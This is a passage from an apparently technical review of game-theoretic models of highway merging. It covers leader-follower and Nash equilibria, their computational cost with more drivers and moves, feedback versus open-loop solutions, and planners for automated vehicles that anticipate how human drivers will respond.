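Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem is nested inside another. A third driver adds a third layer. To evaluate one candidate for $u_1$, the program must find the second driver's best response, and to evaluate each candidate for that response, it must find the third driver's best response.

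If each search tries 50 values, two drivers need 2,500 trials, three need 125,000 and four need 6.25 million. At a million trials per second, the computation takes an eighth of a second for three drivers and more than six seconds for four, by which time the gap in traffic has closed. Good optimisers need far fewer than 50 trials per search, but each extra driver still multiplies the work. The critics probably had this growth in mind more than the number of lane choices.

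One solution is to return to a short list of actions. The two-car controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* compares a handful of accelerations for each car. This is quick and always finds the best pair on the list, but the best braking rate may lie between two entries, and adding entries to fix this makes the running time long again.

The follower's response can also jump when the leader's plan changes slightly. A mainline driver might slow down for a car merging at 25 m/s but maintain speed for one merging at 24 m/s. The value of the leader's plan then changes abruptly somewhere between those speeds, and a program that improves the plan in small steps can get stuck on the worse side of the jump. Each additional driver can introduce more jumps.

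Hu and colleagues consider the exact equilibrium too hard to compute for all but the simplest games in which players choose whole paths. They instead seek a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no player can gain by slightly changing its plan. This weaker condition matters on a ramp, where merging ahead of a car and merging behind it can both be local equilibria, and small improvements to one plan may never lead to the other.

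### What the hardness proofs establish

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

For games with a leader, Hu and colleagues cite a 1985 result by R. G. Jeroslow about players who move in turn, with continuous choices, linear payoffs and linear constraints. With one player, the problem is linear programming, which computers solve quickly, but with two players it is NP-hard. Each additional player moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes whose first level is NP.

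The levels of difficulty reflect how hard it is to check an answer. With one follower, checking a proposed move for the leader means solving that follower's linear programme, which is quick. With two followers, it means solving the game between them, which is NP-hard. Even for a machine that could answer every NP question instantly, this three-player game would be about as hard as an NP-hard problem is for an ordinary computer.

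This result concerns what happens as each player's own problem gains variables and constraints, so it does not prove the critics' claim. It gives no running time for three drivers with a few choices each. With three drivers who each have $m$ actions, working backwards takes $m^3$ steps, so doubling the number of actions per driver multiplies the work by only eight.

The results also describe the worst case. They show that some games are hard, but those games may not resemble a merge. A typical merge might be much easier, although the constraints for avoiding a collision are nonlinear, which adds a difficulty that Jeroslow's games lack.

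Results on followers who choose simultaneously come closer to showing a limit of two drivers. In Yoo and Langari's model, the followers choose in order. If they instead move at the same time, each action by the leader starts a separate game among them, which may have several Nash equilibria. *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* describes how this affects a leader who may commit to a lottery over actions. With one follower, finding the leader's best commitment requires solving one linear programme for each of the follower's actions, so the computation stays manageable.

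With two followers, the difficulty of the leader's problem depends on which equilibrium they reach. If neither randomises and they settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader, the problem is easy. If they settle on the worst one for the leader, *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* proves that it is NP-hard. This jump in difficulty from one follower to two matters little for Yoo and Langari's kind of game, where the leader makes a definite move and the lists of moves are short. Even if their two followers did choose simultaneously, a program could find every equilibrium by checking 27 outcomes.

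Removing the leader doesn't necessarily make a game easier to solve. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) compares Stackelberg equilibria with Nash equilibria, which have no leader, in two-player games. When each player chooses once, a Stackelberg equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. In games with several turns, many versions of the Stackelberg problem become NP-hard, while the Nash problem stays in the same class as before. This partly supports the critics' remark that many moves make the computation harder.

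Bošanský and colleagues studied two-player games in which the players take turns and chance events also occur, as when a car further ahead may or may not brake. Finding the leader's exact best strategy in these games is NP-hard, but their method can approximate it as closely as the user likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. An approximation is enough for a merging car, because its sensors misjudge distances anyway.

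### The number of possible orders

Yoo and Langari fix the order of play in advance. Without a fixed order, $N$ drivers can move in $N!$ orders, which is 6 for three drivers, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight.

Each order is a separate game and may have a different solution. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) examines, in general, when changing the order of the players changes their payoffs. It does in the two-driver merge, where whoever leads gets the gap, but not for two cars whose paths never come near each other.

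The number of orders is a burden only to someone who has to search them. Traffic simulators can simply choose one. In *Beyond Self-Play* (2026), the simulated agents act in a given order, and each takes account of the current situation and the decisions of those before it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi^{i}\big(a^{i}\mid s,a^{1},\dots,a^{i-1}\big).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a^i$ is the action of the $i$th agent in the order, and $\pi^i$ is the rule that gives the probability of that action. Ten agents require ten decisions instead of the evaluation of 59,049 outcomes. But each agent can respond only to agents earlier in the order. A leader's rule must already include any ability to predict its followers, so the hard part of the game has to be solved when the agents acquire their rules.

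### Branch and Play

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Branch and Play, searches over the orders in which players can move. It is for a regulator, such as an air traffic controller, who wants the order with the lowest total cost for everyone. The algorithm has to solve the game for any given order and find the best order without trying them all.

To solve the game for one order, it plans the vehicles one at a time. The leader plans as if it were alone, the next vehicle plans around the leader's path, and so on. Vehicle $i$ minimises

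$$\tilde J^{\,i}=J^{\,i}_{\text{own}}+\sum_{j\ \text{before}\ i}J^{\,ij}_{\text{safe}},$$

where $J^i_{\text{own}}$ covers its own journey and $J^{ij}_{\text{safe}}$ penalises collisions with vehicle $j$. Eight vehicles need eight ordinary planning problems, not eight nested ones, so the time grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

Hu and colleagues prove that this method gives a local Stackelberg equilibrium under certain conditions, even though the leader never predicts anyone's response. The vehicles must affect one another only through collision avoidance, each pair must share the same collision penalty, and each follower must avoid collisions as well as it can, whatever small changes the leader makes. Predicting the followers' responses would then not change the leader's plan. That plan is already the best for the leader's own journey, so the leader could gain only through greater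 safety, and the followers already provide as much of that as they can.

These conditions remove much of what makes a highway game interesting. Yoo and Langari's payoffs do not meet them, because a car ahead lowers a driver's headway payoff long before there is any danger of a collision. In the worked example of a lane change, the cautious leader moved because the rival would want the open road in the vacated lane, which a leader who plans as if alone would not consider.

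The search starts from plans in which all the vehicles ignore one another. No real order should have a lower total cost than these plans. The search next tries different vehicles in first place, then second, and so on, while the vehicles without a place avoid those that have one. If a partial order already has a higher total cost than the best complete plan so far, the program discards every order that begins that way.

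Another shortcut is to ignore the order of vehicles that don't conflict. Suppose only two pairs of cars among eight conflict, and resolving one conflict doesn't create another. Each pair has two possible orders, so four cases cover all 40,320 possible orders of the eight cars.

The algorithm is certain to find the best order only if the individual plans are exactly optimal and the cost of a partial order never exceeds the cost of the full orders that begin with it. Fast planners don't guarantee either condition. Hu and colleagues confirmed their assumptions numerically for one example with four aircraft, in which the search discarded half the branches. The worst-case computation still grows as $N!$, although they report that the algorithm "rarely hits" the worst case.

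The test used simulated aircraft flying on collision courses, with 100 random starting positions for each number of aircraft. The table gives the average time, in seconds, until the last aircraft arrived.

| Aircraft | Branch and Play | First come, first served | Random order | Approximate Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
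| 6 | 22.2 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

With six aircraft, the Nash planner exceeded the 55-second limit in 96% of trials, compared with 2% for Branch and Play. Part of that gap may come from the approximate Nash solver rather than the lack of a leader. Even a random order saved 17 to 20 seconds over the Nash planner, and choosing the best order saved another 5 to 11 seconds. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an agreed order, rather than the best one. Similarly, the two small cars stopped indefinitely when neither led.

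The shortcut for vehicles that don't conflict halved the computing time on average. In a test with six simulated drones, which have 720 possible orders, the search ran twice per second. Worst-case complexity would have been a poor predictor of these running times. The drones took up their formation in 67 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds with a random order.

Hu and colleagues also tried a highway merge with four one-tenth-scale trucks, two on the highway and two joining it. The program at first let one highway truck go ahead of a joining truck. Three seconds later, it found that the other joining truck could merge before the second highway truck arrived, so it swapped their order. At a roundabout, it made a truck give way to two that were about to enter, contrary to the usual rule, because this saved time for the fleet as a whole.

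A fleet of automated trucks can work like this because a central computer broadcasts the order and the trucks share their planned paths. Human drivers don't get this broadcast, and a driver who has right of way will not give it up to improve the average outcome. Branch and Play therefore answers the objection for coordinated vehicles. To predict human drivers, a planner needs to know the order they will follow, which may not be the best one.

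### Human drivers as a flow

Another way to include many drivers is to stop treating them as individuals. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a weaving section, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are close together and cars cross paths to join or leave. A through driver in the outer lane can stay there among the crossing cars or move to the inner lane. The leaders are centrally controlled automated cars, which choose lanes to reduce everyone's total delay. The human drivers are the followers, and each tries to reduce only their own delay.

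The human drivers settle into what traffic engineers call a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching lanes. Let $x$ be the share of the outer lane's through cars that stay. Staying costs $K_sx+B_s$ and moving over costs $K_b(1-x)+B_b$, where the constants depend on the rest of the traffic, so each choice gets worse as more drivers make it. The two costs are equal when

$$x=\Phi=\frac{K_b+B_b-B_s}{K_s+K_b}.$$

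The model has the same few unknowns whether the road carries fifty cars or five thousand. The leaders' problem is still one optimisation inside another, but Wang and colleagues replace the inner one with equations. If $x_h$ is the share made up of human drivers who stay, one of these is

$$x_h\cdot\max(0,\ J_{\text{stay}}-J_{\text{move}})=0,$$

where $J_{\text{stay}}$ and $J_{\text{move}}$ are the two costs. It means that either no human driver stays or staying is no worse than moving. With a matching equation for the drivers who move, an ordinary optimiser can find the leaders' strategy without solving the followers' equilibrium again for each candidate.

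In the numerical example, a few considerate automated cars would not reduce congestion. If all drivers were human, about 60% of through drivers would stay in the outer lane, while total delay would be lowest if about 70% stayed. Suppose 30% of the through cars are automated and all of them stay. Human drivers then find the outer lane more crowded and move over until the share staying is back at 60%, so total delay does not fall. Automated cars can raise the share only when they make up more than 60% of through cars, because by then no human drivers are left in the lane to move out. Delay falls until the automated share reaches about 70% and then stays level.

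These percentages apply only to through cars in the outer lane, and they depend on what drivers want. In another example, with several types of human and automated driver that differ in the weight they give to others' delay, the improvement began only at about 75%. The extra types add a few unknowns to the model, far fewer than one per car.

Wang and colleagues fitted the model to 415 runs of SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and found that it predicted lane choices well in 320 other runs. This shows that a simple formula can reproduce the behavior of simulated drivers, but it doesn't test the formula against real ones. Wang and colleagues also restrict the model to uncongested traffic because its costs don't represent queues. This limits its usefulness as a model of a bottleneck, where queues are the usual reason to intervene.

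A flow also doesn't represent individual drivers. The equilibrium is a long-run average that no single human driver's choice affects. The model can help a road authority estimate how many cars will change lanes before a ramp, but it can't predict whether the driver alongside a particular merging car will yield.

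## What a multi-move game adds

Li, Oyler and colleagues also object that leader-follower models of highway driving "do not consider dynamic (multi-move) scenarios". They mean scenarios in which drivers choose several times and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next one. Yoo and Langari call their own game dynamic because its payoffs depend on distances and speeds, and so change with the traffic. But each driver in their game chooses only once, using the payoffs at the moment of decision.

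### Solving a game again, repeating it and extending it

In a one-move game, each driver chooses once, and those choices determine the payoffs. *HCOMC* (2025), a control method for merging on two-lane highways, still uses such a game for discretionary lane changes. The driver considering a lane change leads and the driver behind in the next lane follows, because the first driver usually meets a traffic situation sooner. The leader either changes lanes or stays. The follower can also change lanes, or it can stay in its lane and accelerate, brake or keep its speed.

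A program can also solve a one-move game again every half-second, using the cars' new positions. The car can then drop a lane change that no longer looks good, so to an observer it may seem to be playing a longer game. But each calculation still treats the current choice as the last one and leaves out the possibility of revising it when the traffic changes.

In the standard theory of repeated games, the same players play the same game many times and remember what happened, so a player may cooperate in one round to avoid retaliation in a later one. This describes a merge poorly, because drivers on a ramp usually meet once and the game changes as the lane runs out.

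Kang and Rakha nevertheless built a repeated game of merging. In their first merging model, the drivers decided only once, when they met. *Modeling Driver Merging Behavior* (2018) lets them decide repeatedly, because drivers often abandon their initial decision after a conflict, and reports an accuracy above 75%. The 2020 version has new payoffs. The merging driver can change lanes, wait for the mainline car to pass, or overtake it and use the gap ahead. The mainline driver can yield or block. Both drivers choose simultaneously every half-second, and the model solves for a Nash equilibrium.

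What makes this game "repeated" is that the payoffs accumulate. If $u_{ij}(t)$ is a driver's payoff at decision $t$ when the merging driver takes action $i$ and the mainline driver takes action $j$, the driver compares the totals

$$U_{ij}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^{\,t-1}u_{ij}(t).$$

If $\delta$ is above 1, recent payoffs count for more than old ones. The sum covers past payoffs, which the driver can no longer change, whereas a player in a standard repeated game cares about future payoffs. The sum works as a memory that stops the driver from reacting to every small change.

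Kang and Rakha tested the model on 1,504 observations from US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, recorded on the morning of 15 June 2005. They fitted the payoffs to 685 observations and predicted the other 819.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One-move game, solved afresh each time | 88.03% |
| Repeated game, $\delta=0.6$ | 80.46% |
| Repeated game, $\delta=1.0$ | 85.35% |
| Repeated game, $\delta=1.4$ | 86.94% |
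| Repeated game, $\delta=1.6$ | 86.45% |

The best repeated game got nine fewer observations right than the game without a memory, a difference too small to matter. The versions that gave the most weight to payoffs from earlier moves did clearly worse. Kang and Rakha accept that these data show no benefit from repetition, and attribute this to the small number of contested merges. The new payoff functions mattered much more, since a one-move game with the previous functions got 75.82% right.

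Kang and Rakha then simulated a contested merge, with the merging car at 75 km/h and 7.5 m ahead of a mainline car at 90 km/h. The one-move game kept switching between decisions, while the repeated game made the merging driver wait steadily until the mainline car had passed. The merging car ended up in the same gap in both versions. Steadier decisions are useful in a traffic simulator, but they did not compare this case with human drivers.

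A better use of the past is to learn about the other driver. In *A Decision Method of Mandatory Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the car plays a series of games with the driver behind the gap and updates its beliefs about that driver's style after each one. The driver's earlier behavior then helps the car predict what the driver will do next.

In a true multi-move game, a driver weighs both a move's immediate payoff and the value of the situation it leads to. For example, a merging driver who drifts towards the line does so partly to see whether the mainline driver brakes, and partly to make braking more likely. A one-move game includes only the drift's immediate payoff.

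### Open-loop, commitment and feedback solutions

With several moves, "the leader moves first" could mean three things, depending on how much the leader fixes in advance and what it can observe later. Let $x_t$ be the positions and speeds of all the cars at move $t$. The leader takes action $a_t$ and the follower responds with $b_t$, which leads to $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,b_t)$. Each player $i$ wants a high total of the payoffs $u_i(x_t,a_t,b_t)$ over all $T$ moves.

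In the open-loop solution, the leader fixes the whole sequence $a_1,\dots,a_T$ at the start, anticipating the sequence the follower will choose as its best response. This is a one-move game in which each move is a complete plan.

In the commitment solution, the leader fixes a rule for each move, $a_t=\gamma_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, and cannot depart from it. A rule can include promises and threats. A mainline driver might promise to make room in five seconds if the merging driver waits now, and to close the gap otherwise, which no fixed sequence of speeds could express. *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games* (Staňková and De Schutter, 2011) calls this the global solution and looks for it indirectly. It first works out what both players would do if the follower cared only about the leader's payoff, then looks for a rule under which the leader keeps to that plan as long as the follower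 does, and penalises the follower otherwise.

In the feedback solution, the leader fixes nothing beyond the current move. At every move, the leader sees the situation and acts, and the follower sees both the situation and that action. The calculation starts at the last move. If $V_i^{t+1}(x)$ is what player $i$ can expect from situation $x$ onwards, with $V_i^{T+1}=0$, then each action at move $t$ is worth

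$$Q_i^t(x,a,b)=u_i(x,a,b)+V_i^{t+1}\big(f(x,a,b)\big).$$

The follower's response and the leader's action are

$$b_t(x,a)=\arg\max_b\,Q_F^t(x,a,b),\qquad a_t(x)=\arg\max_a\,Q_L^t\big(x,a,b_t(x,a)\big).$$

Substituting these two actions into $Q_i^t$ gives $V_i^t(x)$, and the calculation then moves one step earlier. Each step is an ordinary one-move Stackelberg game whose payoffs include the value of the later steps.

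Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024), in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria*, recommend the feedback solution for lane merging because it is subgame perfect, so it remains an equilibrium if something unexpected happens partway through the merge. They also warn that a feedback solution may not exist when the choices are continuous. The follower's response can jump, and the leader's payoff may then approach a best value without reaching it. With a finite list of actions and a rule for breaking ties, a solution always exists.

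### A threat the mainline driver will not carry out

The merging table shows what the leader loses by being able to choose again. Suppose the mainline driver leads and threatens to close the gap if the merging driver goes. The merging driver then goes or waits, and the mainline driver decides whether to carry out the threat. The payoffs are the same as before, with the merging driver's listed first.

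| Mainline driver | If the merging driver goes | If the merging driver waits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep to the threat | −10, −10 | 1, 3 | Merging driver waits |
| May choose again after the entry | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | Merging driver goes |

If the mainline driver's plan is fixed, the merging driver waits, and the mainline driver gets a payoff of 3 without doing anything dangerous. If the mainline driver can choose again, the threat is not credible, as in the one-move merge, and the merging driver goes. The mainline driver's payoff then falls to 1, although neither driver's preferences have changed.

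Here the mainline driver gets a payoff of 3 in both the open-loop and commitment solutions, and 1 in the feedback solution. The mainline driver is called the leader in the feedback solution but doesn't actually lead, because its last decision comes after the merging driver's.

A car driver seems to have no way to commit to such a threat. A carmaker could program an automated car never to brake for merging traffic, but it would still include emergency braking, which makes the threat empty. A loaded lorry comes closest, because it may be unable to slow down in time even if its driver wants to. The feedback solution is therefore the more believable prediction for ordinary cars.

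The feedback leader still keeps a small advantage within each move, because the follower responds to an action the leader has already taken. The size of this advantage depends partly on how long a move lasts. A leader who keeps to an action for two seconds gives the follower time to react. If the model lets the leader choose again every tenth of a second, the leader can reverse an action before a human follower has noticed it.

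### Which models the criticism fits

The multi-move criticism has three premises: published highway models solve for only one move, real manoeuvres consist of several interdependent moves, and solving a short game repeatedly does not give the same result as solving the long one.

The first point fairly described the models that Li, Oyler and colleagues had in mind. Yoo and Langari's merging model includes an acceleration game that extends it slightly further into the future than their discretionary lane-change model, but drivers still can't respond a second time. Engineers were still using one-move games in 2025, as *HCOMC* shows.

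That claim is out of date for the field as a whole. Lin and Tian mention early work that treated merging as a Stackelberg game and as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a course of action over time. The planner that infers whether each mainline driver is a leader or a follower compares paths several seconds long. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues solve a two-car merge with a leader and many moves. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) solves a merge with eight cars and no leader, in which each car chooses an acceleration and a steering angle at every step.

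The critics' own model is also less flexible than the word "multi-move" suggests. Its simulated drivers choose repeatedly among seven actions, but each lane change is a single decision. Once begun, it always continues to completion at a constant forward speed. A driver therefore cannot drift towards the line to see how others react, or turn back if the gap closes.

### How many decisions a merge takes

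Observations of traffic support the idea that drivers merge in stages. *Modeling Freeway Merging in a Weaving Section as a Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2017) describes merging as a series of decisions, and uses recorded traffic to model separately which gaps a driver considers, which one the driver aims for and where the driver moves over. Kang and Rakha describe how, in congestion, drivers on the ramp travel faster than the mainline traffic and sometimes reject their original gap to take one further forward, near the end of the acceleration lane.

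These stages depend on one another. For instance, a driver who speeds up to reach the next gap can no longer easily drop back into the old one. The stages also depend on the other driver's choices. In one of Kang and Rakha's simulated merges, the merging driver first tries to change lanes while the mainline driver blocks. One second later, the merging driver gives up and waits.

Not every merge needs a long game. Kang and Rakha point out that most merges are cooperative, with the mainline driver noticing that the other driver wants to merge and making room. One decision by each driver describes such a merge well enough, which is probably why their one-move game predicted so many correctly. In the driving simulator at Delft, people held a steady acceleration until something prompted them to change it, so even a contested merge may involve only a few decisions by each driver.

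High average accuracy doesn't show that the later decisions are unimportant. Merges in which drivers change their minds are rare and the most likely to end in a crash, so a model could predict nearly all merges correctly but still get most of the dangerous ones wrong. The accuracy figures also depend on how Kang and Rakha identified the drivers' choices. They inferred these choices from the gaps between the cars and corrected the ones that looked wrong, so a driver's brief intention to do something else may not appear in the data.

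### Whether planning again is enough

Many controllers avoid solving a feedback game by using receding-horizon planning, in which they carry out only the first step of an open-loop solution and then plan again. Each new plan starts from the latest situation, so one would expect the result to be close to the feedback solution.

Li, Sojoudi and colleagues argue in an appendix that a re-planned open-loop solution need not match the feedback solution, even when nothing unexpected happens. Their example comes from Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, and appears to be that paper's first game. The leader, here called the guide, wants to bring a second player, the pursuer, to a fixed point. The pursuer wants to catch the guide, and both want to move as little as possible. According to the appendix, the guide moves towards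 the point in the feedback solution and the pursuer follows. In the re-planned open-loop solution, the guide never moves and waits for the pursuer.

A small version of the game helps check this. Both players are on a line, with the guide starting at 2, the pursuer at 6 and the target at 0, and each player gets two moves. After each move, the guide's cost is the square of the pursuer's distance from the target, and the pursuer's cost is the square of its distance from the guide. Each player's cost also includes the square of the distance it just moved.

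| How they play | Guide's positions | Pursuer's positions | Guide's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneously, open-loop, re-planned | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 3.6, 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Simultaneously, feedback | 2, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 14.0 |
| Guide leads, open-loop, re-planned | 2, 0.07, −0.40 | 6, 2.26, 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Guide leads, feedback | 2, 0.07, −0.39 | 6, 2.24, 0.92 | 9.8 |

With simultaneous play, the open-loop and feedback calculations lead to different behavior, and replanning doesn't remove the difference. In the open-loop calculation, the guide takes the pursuer's whole sequence of moves as fixed. The guide would incur a penalty for moving without changing that sequence, so it stays put. Each new plan makes the same assumption, so the guide still doesn't move. In the feedback calculation, the guide accounts for how its own position will affect the pursuer's next move, so it moves to draw the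 pursuer along. Li, Chiu and colleagues had found the same kind of difference between open-loop and feedback Nash solutions.

The table and the appendix show different results for a guide who leads. An open-loop leader has a reason to move at once because it accounts for how the pursuer will respond to its plan. In this small version, it ends up almost exactly where the feedback leader does. With more moves, the two leaders might end up further apart, but neither would have a reason to stand still. The stationary path in the appendix looks like the result of simultaneous play, so it is doubtful evidence about leader-follower games.

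An empty threat is a more reliable example of what replanning can't fix. Suppose an automated car on the mainline computes an open-loop solution with itself as leader. It plans to hold its speed and predicts that the merging driver will treat this plan as final and wait. The merging driver instead expects the car to brake, and merges. When the car replans, it does brake. Replanning corrects the car's own action only after the other car has entered, and the car will make the same wrong prediction at the next ramp.

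Solving a short game repeatedly can still reproduce the long game exactly if the payoffs are right. The feedback solution is a series of one-move games, each with the future value $V^{t+1}$ added to the immediate payoff. The simpler models go wrong because their payoffs omit this value or replace it with a rough guess. Yoo and Langari's penalty for staying in the merge lane is such a guess, because it does not depend on who is coming up behind the current rival.

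Suppose the merging driver can take a tight gap now, for a payoff of 1, or wait for the next gap, which will be the last. With probability $p$ the next mainline driver yields and the merging driver gets 3. Otherwise, the merging driver has to stop at the end of the lane, for a payoff of −4. The expected payoff of waiting is $3p-4(1-p)=7p-4$, so the driver should wait if $p$ is above 5/7 (about 71%). That probability may be above the threshold if the next vehicle is a cautious-looking car and below it if it is a lorry, so a fixed payoff for waiting can't be right in both cases. Solving the game again every half-second with the same fixed payoff won't correct the error.

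The third premise therefore holds for one-move games whose payoffs leave out what happens afterward, and for open-loop plans that rely on non-binding commitments. It fails for a one-move game whose payoffs include the correct future value, though computing that value in time is difficult.

### How the work grows with the number of moves

Three drivers with three actions each have 27 possible outcomes in one move. Over five moves, they have

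$$27^5=14{,}348{,}907$$

possible sequences. A program that checks a million sequences per second needs about 14 seconds for them. Ten moves would take about six and a half years. The number of moves is an exponent here, just as the number of drivers is, which is why the critics single out the combination of many drivers and many moves.

The growth is faster for the commitment solution. If two drivers each have two actions and five moves, the leader has $2^5=32$ fixed sequences to choose from. But a rule has to specify an action after every possible record of the follower's earlier choices. There are $1+2+4+8+16=31$ such records, so there are $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, possible rules. Staňková and De Schutter note that with continuous choices, nobody can in general write down the follower's best response to every rule, so the standard methods of optimal control do not apply.

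The feedback solution can be computed without listing every sequence of moves. Many sequences lead to the same situation, and only the situation matters for what comes next. A program can therefore work backwards over situations, storing one value per player for each, and doubling the number of moves then only doubles the computation.

A multi-move game is hard to compute because the number of possible situations grows so quickly with each added car. Simple models describe a car's motion with four variables: position along the road, position across it, speed and heading. A grid with 20 values for each variable has $20^4=160{,}000$ points for one car. Covering every combination takes 25.6 billion points for two cars and about 4,000 trillion for three. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues write that such grids often make the computation intractable. Twenty values are also coarse, since they would place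 a car on a 200 m stretch of road only to within about 10 m.

For a short game, the grid method is much slower than checking every sequence. Two drivers with three actions each have $9^5=59{,}049$ possible sequences over five moves, which a program can check in a fraction of a second. Working back through the grid would take more than a trillion evaluations, or about 13 days at a million per second. With these numbers, the grid is faster only for games of fourteen or more moves. It produces an answer for every starting situation, so an engineer could calculate the answers once and store them. However, a planner on the road needs the answer for only one situation.

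A computer can easily solve a game in which two drivers each make about five decisions from a short list, and that may be enough for many contested merges. The computation becomes hard when a third or fourth driver matters, when the planner updates its actions many times a second over a long horizon, or when the drivers choose from a continuous range of speeds.

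## Methods that solve multi-move leader-follower games

A grid that covers every traffic situation is too large to use for two or more cars with realistic motion. But a merging car needs a solution only for its current situation and the ones it may soon reach. Since 2016, engineers have used this fact to solve games with many moves, either by improving a path that starts at the cars' current positions or by simplifying the model of how the cars move until a small grid is enough.

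### Planning through the other driver's response

A self-driving car traditionally predicts where other cars will go and plans a path that stays out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that other drivers respond to what the car does, so it can plan with those responses in mind. Their planner solves one optimisation inside another:

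$$u_A^*=\arg\max_{u_A}R_A\big(x_0,u_A,u_H^*(x_0,u_A)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_A)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_A,u_H).$$

Here $x_0$ is the current situation, $u_A$ and $u_H$ are the automated car's and the human's sequences of steering and acceleration, and $R_A$ and $R_H$ are their total payoffs. Sadigh and colleagues estimated $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers payoffs that would explain how people drive.

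In the merging example, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that predicts the driver's response merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. The same method made a car back up slightly at an intersection so that a human driver would go first, although nobody had programmed backing up as a signal. In a user study, the cars seemed able to get people to respond as intended.

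This is an open-loop game with the automated car as leader. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) states the assumptions that the car plans first and that the simulated human knows the car's actual plan. The human then takes that plan as fixed. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), the person "is not playing a game" but only responding.

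In the simulations of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with the nested optimisation took about four times as long as planning against a simple fixed prediction. That may be practical with one human driver. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) calls the method "very computationally intensive" for more than one, and lets each automated car influence only one human while treating everyone else's actions as fixed.

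### Replacing the follower's problem with equations

In *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, Burger, Fischer and colleagues also model an automated leader and one human follower. Their planner avoids solving the follower's optimisation problem again for every candidate plan by replacing it with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the follower's best path must satisfy.

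A small invented example shows how this works. A merging car makes $a$ metres of room by speeding up, the mainline driver makes $b$ metres by braking, and they need at least 10 m between them. The mainline driver dislikes braking and so minimises $b^2$ subject to $a+b\ge 10$. The KKT conditions are

$$2b=\mu,\qquad a+b\ge 10,\qquad \mu\ge 0,\qquad \mu\,(a+b-10)=0.$$

The multiplier $\mu$ measures how quickly the driver's cost would rise if the required gap grew. The last equation means that either the gap is exactly 10 m or the requirement does not affect the driver's cost. The conditions give $b=10-a$ if the merging car makes less than 10 m of room, and $b=0$ otherwise. A program can now choose $a$ and $b$ in a single optimisation, with these conditions as constraints.

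Either-or conditions like the last one violate the assumptions behind standard optimisers. Burger and colleagues therefore relax the condition, which in the example means letting the product rise slightly above zero. This makes the follower's predicted response very slightly wrong, but it lets the optimiser find that response.

The planner looks 6 s ahead in 30 steps. At each step, four numbers describe a car's position, heading and speed, and two describe its controls, so each car's path has 180 numbers. The planner can also enforce limits on steering, acceleration and the distance between the cars, and the researchers present this ability as its main advance.

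The KKT conditions guarantee a best response only if the follower's problem is convex, which roughly means that a path better than all similar paths is also the best overall. Collision avoidance makes the problem non-convex, because a driver can either pass in front of the other car or drop behind it. Burger and colleagues make the problem convex by replacing its constraints with straight-line approximations and its cost with a quadratic one. The planner may then find only the best of a group of similar paths, and miss a better one in which the follower accelerates and goes first.

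The planner was tested in simulated lane changes that began with the leader 10 m ahead of the follower and both cars moving at 10 m/s. When the leader was rewarded for slowing the follower down, it moved in front and braked. When the leader instead had only its own driving costs and the follower wanted to go faster, the leader changed lanes at once and forced the follower to brake.

The small example has the same problem. A leader who minimises only $a^2$ chooses $a=0$ and leaves the mainline driver to make all 10 m of room. One remedy from Burger and colleagues is to include the follower's cost in the leader's objective, which here means minimising $(1-\alpha)a^2+\alpha b^2$. Each driver then makes 5 m of room at $\alpha=0.5$, while the merging driver makes 9.9 m at $\alpha=0.99$. In the simulations, the leader sped up to help the follower at $\alpha=0.5$, but at 0.99 it could drive as timidly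 as a planner that only keeps out of other cars' way.

Their other remedy limits how hard the leader may make the follower brake. With a limit of 2 m/s², the leader accelerated during the lane change and the follower braked more gently. The limit seems easier to set than $\alpha$, because an engineer can base it on how much braking drivers find acceptable. But it applies only to the braking that the planner predicts, and a driver who notices the merging car a second late will have to brake harder.

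### A long game on a small grid

Burger and colleagues assume that a human can predict the automated car's path well enough over short horizons, and they apply this assumption to a six-second plan. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider it unrealistic except over very short horizons. They also object that a human who takes the car's plan as fixed will never try to influence it.

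One method splits the problem between two planners. A strategic planner solves a feedback game over 5 s, in ten half-second moves, so no driver has to know a plan in advance. A tactical planner then works out the car's detailed path for the next half-second.

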